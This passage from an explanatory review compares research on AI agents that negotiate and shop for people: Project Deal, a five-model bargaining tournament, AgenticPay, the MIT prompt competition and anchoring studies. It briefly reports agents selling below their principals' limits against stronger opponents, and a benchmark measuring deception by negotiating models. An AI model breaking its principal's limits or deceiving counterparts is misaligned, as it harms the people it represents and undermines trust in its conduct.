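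Participants also ranked the four runs from best to worst after seeing what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. An average fairness rating near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And people were ranking whole bundles of goods, where getting the right book probably matters more than saving $2.45 on it. Anthropic's data show that people can have a measurably worse agent without complaining, even when they can see the alternative results, but the data don't prove that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one.

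In an ordinary market, nobody would see what deal a different agent would have reached. A buyer who pays $91 for an item worth $100 to them sees a gain of $9, but can't know that a better agent would have paid $81. Competition between providers won't do much to correct this disadvantage, because customers can't observe it.

That is more worrying if some people can afford better agents than others. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting, Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, thinks powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to pay for a representative. But she also thinks the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

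### Did it help to tell the agent to be aggressive?

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to negotiate hard and make low opening bids. Others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive negotiation, then compared the results.

Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which was also not a significant difference.

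The data are less decisive than Anthropic's conclusion that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. For buyers, the p-value implies a 95% interval for the effect of aggressive instructions that runs from paying about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Anthropic also assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own instructions, so people who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. An asking price is also an instruction, so if some sellers bargained hard by naming a high price, controlling for that price removes part of the effect of bargaining hard. But the higher asking prices could equally mean that these participants had more valuable things to sell.

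Anthropic notes that the result conflicts with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. But *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's larger and more controlled sequel, varied both the models and the instructions and again found that the model made more difference. So Anthropic's conclusion is probably right for the kinds of instructions it tried, but Project Deal alone doesn't establish it.

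Project Deal has other limits. The participants were volunteers from one company who would meet their trading partners at work, which gave them a reason not to drive hard bargains. Little money was at stake. All the agents were Claude models, so the results don't show how Claude would do against another company's model. Anthropic charges more for Opus than for Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the better model is worth the extra money. Random assignment makes it harder for that interest to influence the results, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

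### A tournament between five models

Simulated sales avoid several of these problems, because the experimenters set both sides' reservation prices and can have models from different companies negotiate with each other. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared 2025 versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

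Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself, for a total of 25 pairings. All of them negotiated over the same 600 products, taken from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A bargaining range existed for 400 of the products but not for the other 200, where the right result was an impasse. Neither agent knew in advance whether a worthwhile deal was possible.

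The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. The agents could chat freely but had to use a separate command to make an offer, so it was always clear whether a price was binding. They could also look up the product's past high and low prices.

All the models received the same written advice to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and calculate their gain before accepting anything. The differences between them therefore come from how well each model applied the advice.

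The table covers the 400 products with a bargaining range, and its figures are averages over all five counterparts. The score is the surplus share in completed deals multiplied by the agreement rate, so an impasse counts as zero. DeepSeek-V3's agreement rates are derived from its other two figures.

| | Share as buyer | Agreement rate | Score | Share as seller | Agreement rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
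| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 33.1% | 49.6% | about 92% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |

In the running example, the item costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. At these shares, o3 would buy it for about $81 on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash for about $90. As sellers, o3 would get about $91 and DeepSeek-V3 about $80.

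Almost all of o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer came from better terms. If Flash had kept its usual terms but closed as many deals as o3, its score would have risen only from 21.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a large share as a seller partly by holding out for better terms, and it had the lowest agreement rate of any seller. It still came second, because the larger share more than made up for the lost deals.

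### Why o3 won

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the item's cost, while the other four opened at about twice the cost. For an item that costs $60, o3 would open at about $182 and the others at $118 to $128. o3 then made the largest concessions, giving up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost in an average round. One such concession would bring its price down to about $115, close to where the others started, so o3 would have given its buyer a big concession while losing almost nothing compared with its rivals.

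As a buyer, by contrast, o3 conceded the least. In each round, it gave up an average of 47% of the remaining gap between its offer and its maximum, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67%. If both had a maximum of $100 and opened at $60, o3 would offer about $89 after two average concessions, and Flash would offer almost $96.

Although Flash was the softer buyer, it closed the fewest deals, because it also gave up early. Its negotiations as a buyer lasted 5.7 rounds on average, the shortest of any model. Bergemann and colleagues warn that an agent with "helpful and agreeable" defaults can therefore do badly on both price and deals closed when it is buying.

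They also interpret o3's success as price discrimination, which means charging each customer the most they will pay. When o3 was selling, it got 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of o3, or prices of about $95 and $87 in the running example. But a seller that lowered its price on a fixed schedule would also get more from buyers that accept early, so this doesn't show that o3 worked out how much each buyer would pay.

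The experimenters also did not vary the tactics separately from the models. With only five models, it is unclear whether o3 won because it opened with a high price or because it differs from the others in some other way. To find out, the experimenters would need to make the same model open high in some negotiations and low in others.

Weak buyers got their smallest share of the surplus on cheap goods. When Bergemann and colleagues divided the results into five tiers by reservation price, o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% in every tier, while Flash's rose from 17% in the cheapest tier to 30% in the most expensive. Expensive goods usually have a wider bargaining range, so a mistake of a given size takes up a smaller share of it. Conceding $5 too much uses up half of a $10 range but only 1% of a $500 range. A weak agent may therefore lose the largest share of the surplus on the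 small purchases that people are most willing to delegate, although it will usually lose more dollars on expensive ones.

### General ability or bargaining skill?

When both models come from the same company, the more capable one has usually bargained better. Opus beat Haiku in Anthropic's market, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles in the tournament. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, GPT-5.2 also got better terms when buying from GPT-5-mini than when buying from another copy of itself.

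Comparisons between different companies' models are less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller. In the supply-chain experiment, Qwen3-Max was a strong buyer and a poor seller. This suggests that results depend on more than general ability, which should help a model in both roles.

Price is also a poor guide to how well a model negotiates. When Bergemann and colleagues ran the tournament, OpenAI charged the same rate per word for GPT-4.1 as for o3, yet o3 scored 14 points higher as a buyer and 19 points higher as a seller. o3 does cost more per negotiation, because OpenAI also bills for the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4.1 and was slightly better at buying.

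Bergemann and colleagues conclude that performance depends on a model's strategy and is not inherent in its scale. Their tournament supports the link to strategy, since the strategies clearly differed and the differences fit the results. But it doesn't rule out an effect of scale, because the researchers never compared models that differed only in size, and a more capable model may be better at choosing and keeping to a strategy.

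An agent's performance also depends on its scaffolding, the software and instructions around the model. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that compared language models with business-school students, found that scaffolding greatly improved weak and middling models but helped the best ones much less. A principal with a weaker model may therefore be able to close part of the gap without paying for a stronger one. *PieArena* also found differences between models in deception, accuracy with numbers and obedience to instructions that weren't visible in the deals themselves, so the model that negotiates the best prices is not necessarily the best representative.

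### Does the ranking change with the opponent?

As in the supply-chain experiment, a model's share depended heavily on its counterpart. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 24.3% as a buyer in the tournament but got only 11.6% when o3 was selling. o3 averaged 47.2% as a buyer but got 61.8% when DeepSeek-V3 was selling.

These swings are nevertheless quite predictable. The average buyer in the tournament got 37.1% of the surplus, and o3 did 10.1 points better than that as a buyer. As a seller, DeepSeek-V3 left its buyers 50.4%, 13.3 points more than the average seller did. Adding both differences to 37.1% gives a prediction of 60.5% for o3 buying from DeepSeek-V3, close to the actual 61.8%. The same method gives 10.2% for Flash buying from o3, and the actual figure was 11.6%. The predictions are also within a point when o3 and DeepSeek-V3 each negotiate with a copy of themselves.

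So a model's skill in each role again seems fairly stable. A single ranking would be misleading, but separate scores for buying and selling would predict most results. This helps a principal who doesn't know which model the other side is using. If the scores do add up in this way, the agent that buys best from one seller will also buy best from the others.

Broken limits don't follow this pattern. When no worthwhile deal was possible, GPT-4.1 still sold below its minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3%, so it almost never did this with the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below its minimum in 9.5% of its negotiations with o3 and almost never with other buyers. When o3 sold to o3, neither agent broke its limit. An agent can therefore keep to its principal's limits in every test against ordinary counterparts and still break them against a stronger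 one.

### Models released since mid-2026

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of which AI gets the better deal when two agents bargain. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes 15,000 negotiations among five leading models but doesn't name the models or the paper. The numbers and the university match Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, so this is most likely the same study of the same 2025 models, not new evidence about current ones.

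Some evidence on newer models comes from shopping, where the agent chooses between offers and does not negotiate with anyone. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose Christmas gifts from invented online catalogues. Some catalogues contained a fake bargain with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price that was a quarter or a fifth of the normal one. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the results in *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026).

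Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 216, or 60%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon chose it 16% of the time. The gap between Anthropic's largest and smallest models evidently remains, at least in spotting a bad offer. But a Claude Sonnet model, from the middle of Anthropic's range, chose the fake 57% of the time, almost as often as Haiku. Instructions also made a large difference. The models bought the fake in 19% of cases when Manić just asked for a product, and in 53% when he asked for the best value for money.

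## Does it matter who sells, who buys and who names the first price?

It often does, but the advantage doesn't always go to the same side. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, all five models scored higher as sellers than as buyers. Other experiments found an even split or an advantage for buyers. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prices that experimenters gave the agents before haggling began.

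### A benchmark in which sellers do better

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested five models on 111 buying and selling tasks, from a used phone to a business worth about $100,000. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. Every agent has a private limit and names a price in every message. The two sides have a deal when their prices match, and the negotiation fails after 20 rounds without a deal.

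A side that closes a valid deal in round t with a surplus share of s scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (45 + 55s).

The 45 points are for closing any deal, the 55 points are for a good price, and the first factor lowers the score by about 1% for each extra round. Each side loses 2.6 points if the negotiation fails. If the $85 sale in the running example closed in round four, the seller would score 77.0 and the buyer 63.7.

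The first four columns of figures cover negotiations between copies of the same model. The seller's share is an estimate from the two scores. The last column shows how much higher each model scored as a seller than as a buyer when it faced the other models.

| | Seller score | Buyer score | Gap | Seller's share of surplus | Gap in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 22.6 | about 71% | 26.9 |
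| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 12.6 | about 62% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 | 61.1 | 12.2 | about 62% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9 | 47.6 | 11.3 | about 64% | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 25.2 | 1.1 | about 53% | 6.5 |

The scoring formula is the same for both roles, so it can't have produced the gap. If the price in the example were $75 instead of $85, the two scores would swap. The position of the two limits doesn't favour either role, because the formula measures each side's gain as a fraction of the bargaining range. Liu and colleagues suggest that selling may be easier to optimise under their scoring, but the agents' instructions don't mention the score.

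The asking price is a more likely cause. The seller's instructions contain a starting price as well as a minimum, while the buyer's contain only a maximum. In the *Quick Start* example in AgenticPay's software documentation, the seller's minimum is $80 and the buyer's maximum is $120, but the seller starts at $150 and the product description gives a price of $180. AgenticPay's *Examples* has asking prices of $250 for a range of $150 to $200 and $600 for a range of $350 to $500. The benchmark's own tasks may use other numbers, but if they follow the same pattern, every buyer has to haggle down from a price above the whole range.

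Buyers speak first in AgenticPay, so the sellers' advantage can't come from making the first offer. But according to AgenticPay's *Core Concepts*, the software gives agents a record of the negotiation at each turn, and that record includes the seller's current asking price. A buyer may have seen that price before naming its own.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so the smaller gaps could be noise. Llama did better as a buyer (20.2) than as a seller (16.5) in the simplest tasks, which had one buyer, one seller and one product. Competition had less effect than it should have. Claude's gap in favour of sellers was larger when several sellers faced one buyer (18.5 points) than when several buyers faced one seller (9.7), although a buyer who can choose between sellers ought to get better prices. GPT-5.2's gap was almost the same in both cases.

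### How an opening offer affects the final price

The seller's first offer sets a ceiling on the price, because sellers rarely raise their price later, and the buyer's first offer similarly sets a floor. Concessions start from the offers already made, so a seller that opens higher will still be asking for more after conceding the same amount. If the two sides settle by meeting in the middle, a higher opening from the seller also raises the agreed price.

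Language models tend to meet in the middle. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), copies of GPT-4 haggled over a single item, and each new offer closely tracked the average of the previous two.

Suppose both agents in the running example (cost $60, value $100) follow that rule exactly, and the buyer answers any opening offer with $60. Only the seller's first offer changes.

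| | Seller opens at $120 | Seller opens at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first offer | $60 | $60 |
| Seller's second offer | $90 | $105 |
| Buyer's second offer | $75 | $82.50 |
| Seller's third offer | $82.50 | $93.75 |
| Buyer's third offer | $78.75 | $88.13 |
| Price they approach | $80 | $90 |

Opening $30 higher raises the final price by $10 and the seller's share from 50% to 75%. Each step is half as long as the one before and goes in the opposite direction, so the price ends up two thirds of the way from the first offer to the first counteroffer:

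final price = (first offer + 2 × counteroffer)/3.

The effect is larger if the buyer bases its counteroffer on the asking price. A buyer that always offers half would answer $120 with $60, as before, but $150 with $75. The price would then approach $100, which would leave the buyer with no gain.

Under this rule, the counteroffer has twice the weight of the first offer, so making the first offer is not an advantage in itself. In one of AgenticPay's sample transcripts, a GPT-5.2 buyer offered $120 for a jacket and the seller asked for $140. They settled at $133, close to the $133.33 the rule predicts. The other sample transcripts fit less closely.

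### How strong is the evidence for anchoring?

In 100 of Bianchi and colleagues' games, the rank correlation between the seller's first offer and the final price was 0.716, where 1 means the two always rose together. Anchoring may not account for all of this, because the researchers drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40, and a seller with a higher cost has good reason both to open higher and to refuse low offers.

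When Bianchi and colleagues made the item worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it cost, GPT-4, as the buyer, answered the seller's first offer with a higher one in 41% of games. This is hard to explain as sensible bargaining. They suspect the model believed it had to meet the seller somewhere in the middle, even when the asking price was already a good deal.

A better test of anchoring is to change the opening price and keep everything else the same. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports such a test with GPT and Gemini models that haggled over a camera. Final prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than when it opened at $520. Prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer, and the revised version of the study, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), also reports this result. This suggests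 that speaking first is an advantage, but a buyer who opens also chooses its price without having seen the seller's.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), the researchers instructed some sellers to use an anchor. In one example, two copies of GPT-4o negotiated over an apartment. The ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150, while the anchoring seller opened at $2,850 and settled at $2,400. With an opening $300 higher, the final price was $250 higher, far more than the $100 that the averaging rule predicts if the buyer's counteroffer stays fixed. Either the buyer's offers rose too, or the instruction also made the seller concede less.

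In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers examined closely, the GPT-4o buyers expressed more satisfaction when the seller used an anchor, although they paid more. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of the 50.

### Do agents adjust to their bargaining power?

Good negotiators open and concede differently when they have other options or plenty of time. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, and compared them with people negotiating the sale of the same house. Both sides knew the asking price was $240,000. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the difference.

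The human negotiators settled at a median of $230,000. Shah and colleagues ran 100 self-play negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. All four models favoured the buyer, and the $225,000 price gave the buyer the entire surplus, even though the asking price was above the bargaining range.

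The agents may have made low offers simply because they were following the buyer's instructions. Shah and colleagues reproduce instructions from a later part of the study, which give the buyer a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum. A buyer that opens at its target and refuses to move will get the whole surplus from a seller willing to accept its minimum. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the low offers as a failure to work out what the other side would accept.

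To describe how offers move over time, the study fits a separate curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Here d is the centre of the offers, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, a is the speed of the change, and c determines when it happens. The curve can describe a negotiator who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again, which the 1998 formula by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings cannot.

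By this measure, the human buyers made most of their concessions in a short burst, while the model buyers spread theirs out more. But the final prices are much better evidence than these curves. The negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, which is very little data for a curve with four adjustable numbers. The study also describes d as the opening offer, which can't be right, because d is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, so they would have agreed immediately.

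Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides more or less power. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry, while a weak buyer had no alternatives and a family that needed to move. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars when the agents also had details of the house and of recent sales nearby.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
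|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

Prices moved in the expected direction only with GPT-4.1-mini, and only when the buyer's power changed. With o4-mini, weak sellers got $8,700 more than strong ones. When GPT-4.1-mini wasn't given the details of the house and nearby sales, it settled at $225,000 in every scenario, so this information affected its price more than any change in power did.

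The experiment probably understates how well agents can adjust. The weak seller's instructions said to sell "come what may", but also to refuse anything below $225,000 and to prefer $240,000. The price limits were the same in every scenario, and an agent that follows explicit numbers has some reason to ignore the story around them. When Liang and Xu stated patience as a number, their agents adjusted to it. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but a test of four small models can't establish that.

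### Experiments without a seller advantage

The seller advantage mostly disappears when there is no asking price and nobody goes first. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), both agents submitted a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself over cheap groceries such as rice and soap.

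When neither agent knew the other's limit, sellers got about 47% of the surplus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, 51% with GPT-5.2, 56% with GPT-5.5 and 60% with Qwen3.5-9B. When both knew both limits, sellers got half or slightly less with every model.

Contrary to theory, agents got the larger share of the surplus when only they didn't know the other side's limit. Sellers got between 62% and 68% when only they were uninformed, and buyers got between 58% and 70% when only they were. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the uninformed agent makes an ambitious offer and the informed one concedes towards it.

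Buyers have done better than sellers in other studies. In Bianchi and colleagues' main comparison of four models, the seller always made the first offer, yet most pairings settled below the midpoint between the seller's cost of 40 and the buyer's value of 60. When GPT-4 was the buyer, the average price was 41. Prices may have been low partly because GPT-3.5 misinterpreted its goal in 20% of its games as selling for exactly its cost. In Liang and Xu's newer supply-chain experiment, buyers got 53.5% of the surplus on average across nine models, though sellers got more than half with four of the nine.

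The seller advantage also varies between models in the same game. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that it was almost 20 points larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 when both negotiated in English, though both models are now old.

### What causes the seller advantage?

GPT-5.2 negotiated with a copy of itself in three of these studies. As the seller, it got about 71% of the surplus in AgenticPay, 62% in the supply-chain study and 51% in the grocery experiment. The set-up must matter a great deal, because a general skill at selling would not by itself explain such a wide range.

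Making the first offer is not enough to explain an advantage, because the side that spoke first lost both in AgenticPay, where it was the buyer, and in Bianchi and colleagues' games, where it was the seller. The asking price fits more of the evidence, especially if a target price in the buyer's instructions can offset its effect, as may have happened in the house sale.

AgenticPay's ordinary instructions don't support another possible explanation, that buyers concede because they have to obtain the item. They tell the seller to seek a deal "that benefits both parties" and the buyer to get the best price within its budget. But pressure on the buyer can affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 different personalities and used a score that is highest for quick, even splits. Against an aggressive seller, budget-conscious buyers averaged 92.7 and busy professionals 44.1.

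Liu and colleagues suspect that models were trained on more text about persuasive selling than about careful buying. That could explain part of the gap, but the effect would have to be weak enough to disappear in several of the grocery negotiations.

An experimenter could separate these causes by making the two roles mirror images of each other. In the running example, the midpoint of the bargaining range is $80, so the mirror image of a $120 asking price is a buyer's advertisement offering $40. The experimenter would run negotiations with the asking price, the advertisement, both or neither, and let each side speak first half the time. Both agents would get the same instructions apart from the reversed roles, and in some runs one of them would be under pressure to close. If the advantage goes to whichever side posted a price, anchoring is the cause. If sellers still do better with no posted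 price, equal turns and matching instructions, the models have probably learned to sell better than they buy.

A programmed counterpart would suit this test better than self-play. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents, each in 1,800 negotiations, against a counterpart whose limits and tactics the researchers control. Their software can also set which side makes the first offer. If the programmed buyer and seller had exactly mirrored limits and tactics, any remaining difference between an agent's results in the two roles would come from the agent itself.

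## Does persuasive language change the result?

Tone seems to affect whether two agents reach a deal more than it affects the price. In the MIT competition, agents with friendly instructions closed more deals, and agents with assertive instructions got better terms in the deals they closed. But an instruction that makes an agent sound tougher usually also makes it ask for more, so few of these results show the effect of wording alone.

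### The MIT competition

In early 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to compete at writing prompts (written instructions) that would turn a language model into a good negotiator. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). All the prompts ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was small and cheap even then, so differences in the results came from the prompts.

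Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and 254 of them then submitted prompts for a preliminary tournament, in which agents negotiated over a used table. Entrants revised their prompts after seeing how their agents had done, and 197 people submitted one for the final. The final had three scenarios: a chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract. Only the price was negotiable in the chair sale. The two contracts had several terms that mattered differently to each side, so the agents could gain by log-rolling, which means conceding on less important terms in return for more important ones.

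Every agent met every other agent in both roles, which made 38,612 negotiations per scenario and 180,098 in total, including the preliminary tournament. Liang and Xu, citing the version published in PNAS in 2026, give the total as 182,812.

The researchers judged the agents on how much they claimed for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how the counterpart rated the experience and how few messages they needed. In the chair sale, an agent scored the difference between the agreed price and the price at a used-furniture shop, and an impasse scored zero. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 for an impasse. The counterpart agents gave their ratings by answering a questionnaire that psychologists had designed for human negotiators. It covers the outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship.

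Vaccaro and colleagues measured tone by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth means friendliness, empathy and an interest in the other side's needs. Dominance means assertiveness and pressing one's own interests, and a prompt can score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts as a check, and those ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores describe the prompts people wrote, not the messages the agents sent.

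### More deals or better terms

Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often in both the price-only sales and the contracts. In the contracts, they also earned more points and created more value with their counterparts, because they closed more deals. Among completed deals, warmer agents earned significantly fewer points, and the two sides' total was not significantly higher. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they completed.

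More deals could make up for worse terms because so many negotiations failed. In the rental scenario, the agents agreed only 63% of the time and averaged 1,900 points. If that average counts each impasse as 500 points, as the scoring rules imply, the average deal was worth about 2,720 points. An agent that raised its agreement rate from 63% to 73% could accept about 300 fewer points per deal and still average 1,900.

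The same arithmetic shows how much of the difference between agents came from how often they closed deals. The third column of the table below gives the range of results we would see if all agents got average terms and differed only in that rate.

| | Agreement rate, lowest to highest agent | Range expected from agreement rates alone | Actual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | 39% to 87% | about 1,370 to 2,430 points | 1,378 to 2,460 points |
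| Employment contract | 44% to 84% | about 1,220 to 1,880 points | 1,258 to 1,882 points |
| Chair sale | 40% to 86% | about $16 to $35 | $9.80 to $49.13 |

In the contracts, agreement rates alone would produce almost exactly the observed range. In the chair sale, the observed range is about twice as wide as agreement rates alone would produce, so the terms must have mattered more. A friendly agent that concedes too much therefore has more to lose in a simple sale than in these contracts.

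Warmer agents also got better ratings from their counterparts. The study's design partly produced this result, because GPT-4.5's scoring instructions counted advice on pleasing the counterpart as warmth, and the entrants knew that the competition would reward pleasing the counterpart. The ratings are also only a rough guide to what people would feel. When Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI model predict people's ratings from transcripts of negotiations they took part in, the correlation with the actual ratings was 0.58. And because every negotiation was a one-off, agents couldn't benefit later from making a good impression, as a real buyer might with a regular supplier.

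### A bully, a therapist and a planner

MIT Sloan describes three entrants that illustrate the pattern. One, "The Art of the Deal," was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and told that fairness did not matter. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so many impasses that it struggled to claim value even for itself.

The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" read, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist," and made building rapport the agent's main goal. But it also instructed the agent to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. The agent did well at closing deals, at creating and claiming value, and in its counterparts' ratings.

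One successful example can't establish that the best agent is both warm and dominant. Vaccaro and colleagues' statistical model estimates separate effects for warmth and dominance and adds them together. They left out a term for the combination, partly to keep the model simple, so it can't show whether the two qualities together work better than the sum of their separate effects.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its author had it reason in writing before each negotiation, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same prompt, which had the agent first work out its role, its goals and how much each term was worth. The agent then set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, considered what the counterpart probably wanted, and compared several strategies before choosing one. The agent also had to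 hide all this from its counterpart.

That agent earned the most points in the two contracts, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and got the second-highest ratings from its counterparts. Its counterparts never saw its reasoning, so its success is not evidence that persuasive language works. It may have made better offers. The same instructions would probably help less today, because many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, and GPT-4o-mini did not.

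### Did the tone cause the results?

The effects of warmth and dominance are correlations across 197 prompts. People chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, and the researchers did not vary a prompt's tone while keeping the rest the same. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also tell the agent to accept any deal that beats its fallback. The statistical model accounts only for warmth and dominance, so its estimate for warmth would include the effect of that instruction.

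Dominance is an even more mixed measure. GPT-4.5's scoring instructions listed advice on setting anchors, using a good fallback and answering counteroffers as examples of dominance. An agent with such advice will probably open with a more ambitious price, which can improve the final price however politely the agent words it. Dominant agents may therefore have got better terms because of the prices they proposed rather than their wording.

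The large number of negotiations gives a precise estimate of how well each prompt did, but it doesn't solve this problem because there are still only 197 prompts to compare. The researchers' significance tests rightly account for this.

Vaccaro and colleagues also measured features of the messages, such as thanks, apologies, questions and hedges like "maybe", and related them to both the prompts and the outcomes. This examines the wording more directly, but the course of the negotiation can also affect the wording, since an agent may thank its counterpart because they are about to agree.

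The competition probably exaggerates how much a prompt's tone matters in ordinary use. The researchers began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. They added this because it made agents follow the prompts more closely in early trials. Without it, an agent would presumably keep more of its usual habits.

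The entrants seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion about warmth. The researchers could follow 157 people from the preliminary tournament to the final, and on average these people made their prompts less warm and more dominant. They had just seen how their agents compared with others in the table sale, where a better price was the only way to gain more from a deal. The average agreement rate fell from 75% in the table sale to 68% in the chair sale. The agents may have agreed less often because they had become more aggressive, though the two sales also differed in other ways.

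### Negotiating without words

Liang and Xu reran their supply-chain experiment, letting the agents send each other offers but no messages. If wording matters a great deal, removing it should change the outcome.

Buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's, so how the models tend to divide the surplus doesn't depend entirely on what they say to each other.

But the shares did change. When GPT-5-mini negotiated against itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% with messages to 51.3% without them. In the running example, that would lower the price from about $83 to $79.50. The shares also shifted towards buyers with OpenAI's baseline model, but towards sellers with Google's mid-tier and flagship models.

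Liang and Xu conclude that words do "strategic work". The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that eloquent agents beat blunt ones, because both sides were copies of the same model and lost the ability to talk at the same time. The rerun shows which role benefited from conversation, and that varied by model. Removing messages may also change how a model plans, in which case the different results wouldn't be due to persuasion.

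### Why warmth mattered in one experiment and words mattered less in another

Impasses may explain why the two studies differ. Warmth helped in the MIT competition by preventing them, but nearly every negotiation in the main supply-chain experiment ended in a deal anyway, so there were hardly any impasses to prevent.

This difference must come from the prompts and the scenarios, not the choice of model, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini. It was one of Liang and Xu's three baseline models, which together agreed in 96.8% of their negotiations, so its own agreement rate must have been at least 90%. In the final of the MIT competition, it agreed only 63% to 69% of the time. MIT's entrants could write instructions that provoked the other side, and the organisers reminded every agent that it could walk away. Liang and Xu gave all their agents a common set of instructions and told them that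 both sides would get nothing if they failed to agree.

The supply-chain agents also had less to discuss, because they had only two terms to settle and one unknown, the level of demand. In the MIT competition, a tenant's agent could learn from the conversation which terms the landlord cared about. In principle, conversation is therefore more useful when a contract has several terms.

Warm agents showed little sign of using the conversation to discover good trades, however. Their completed deals were not worth significantly more in total, as they should have been if friendliness had helped the two sides find such trades. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that agents often fail to use what they know about the other side's priorities. Warmth seems to have kept the conversation going without improving its results.

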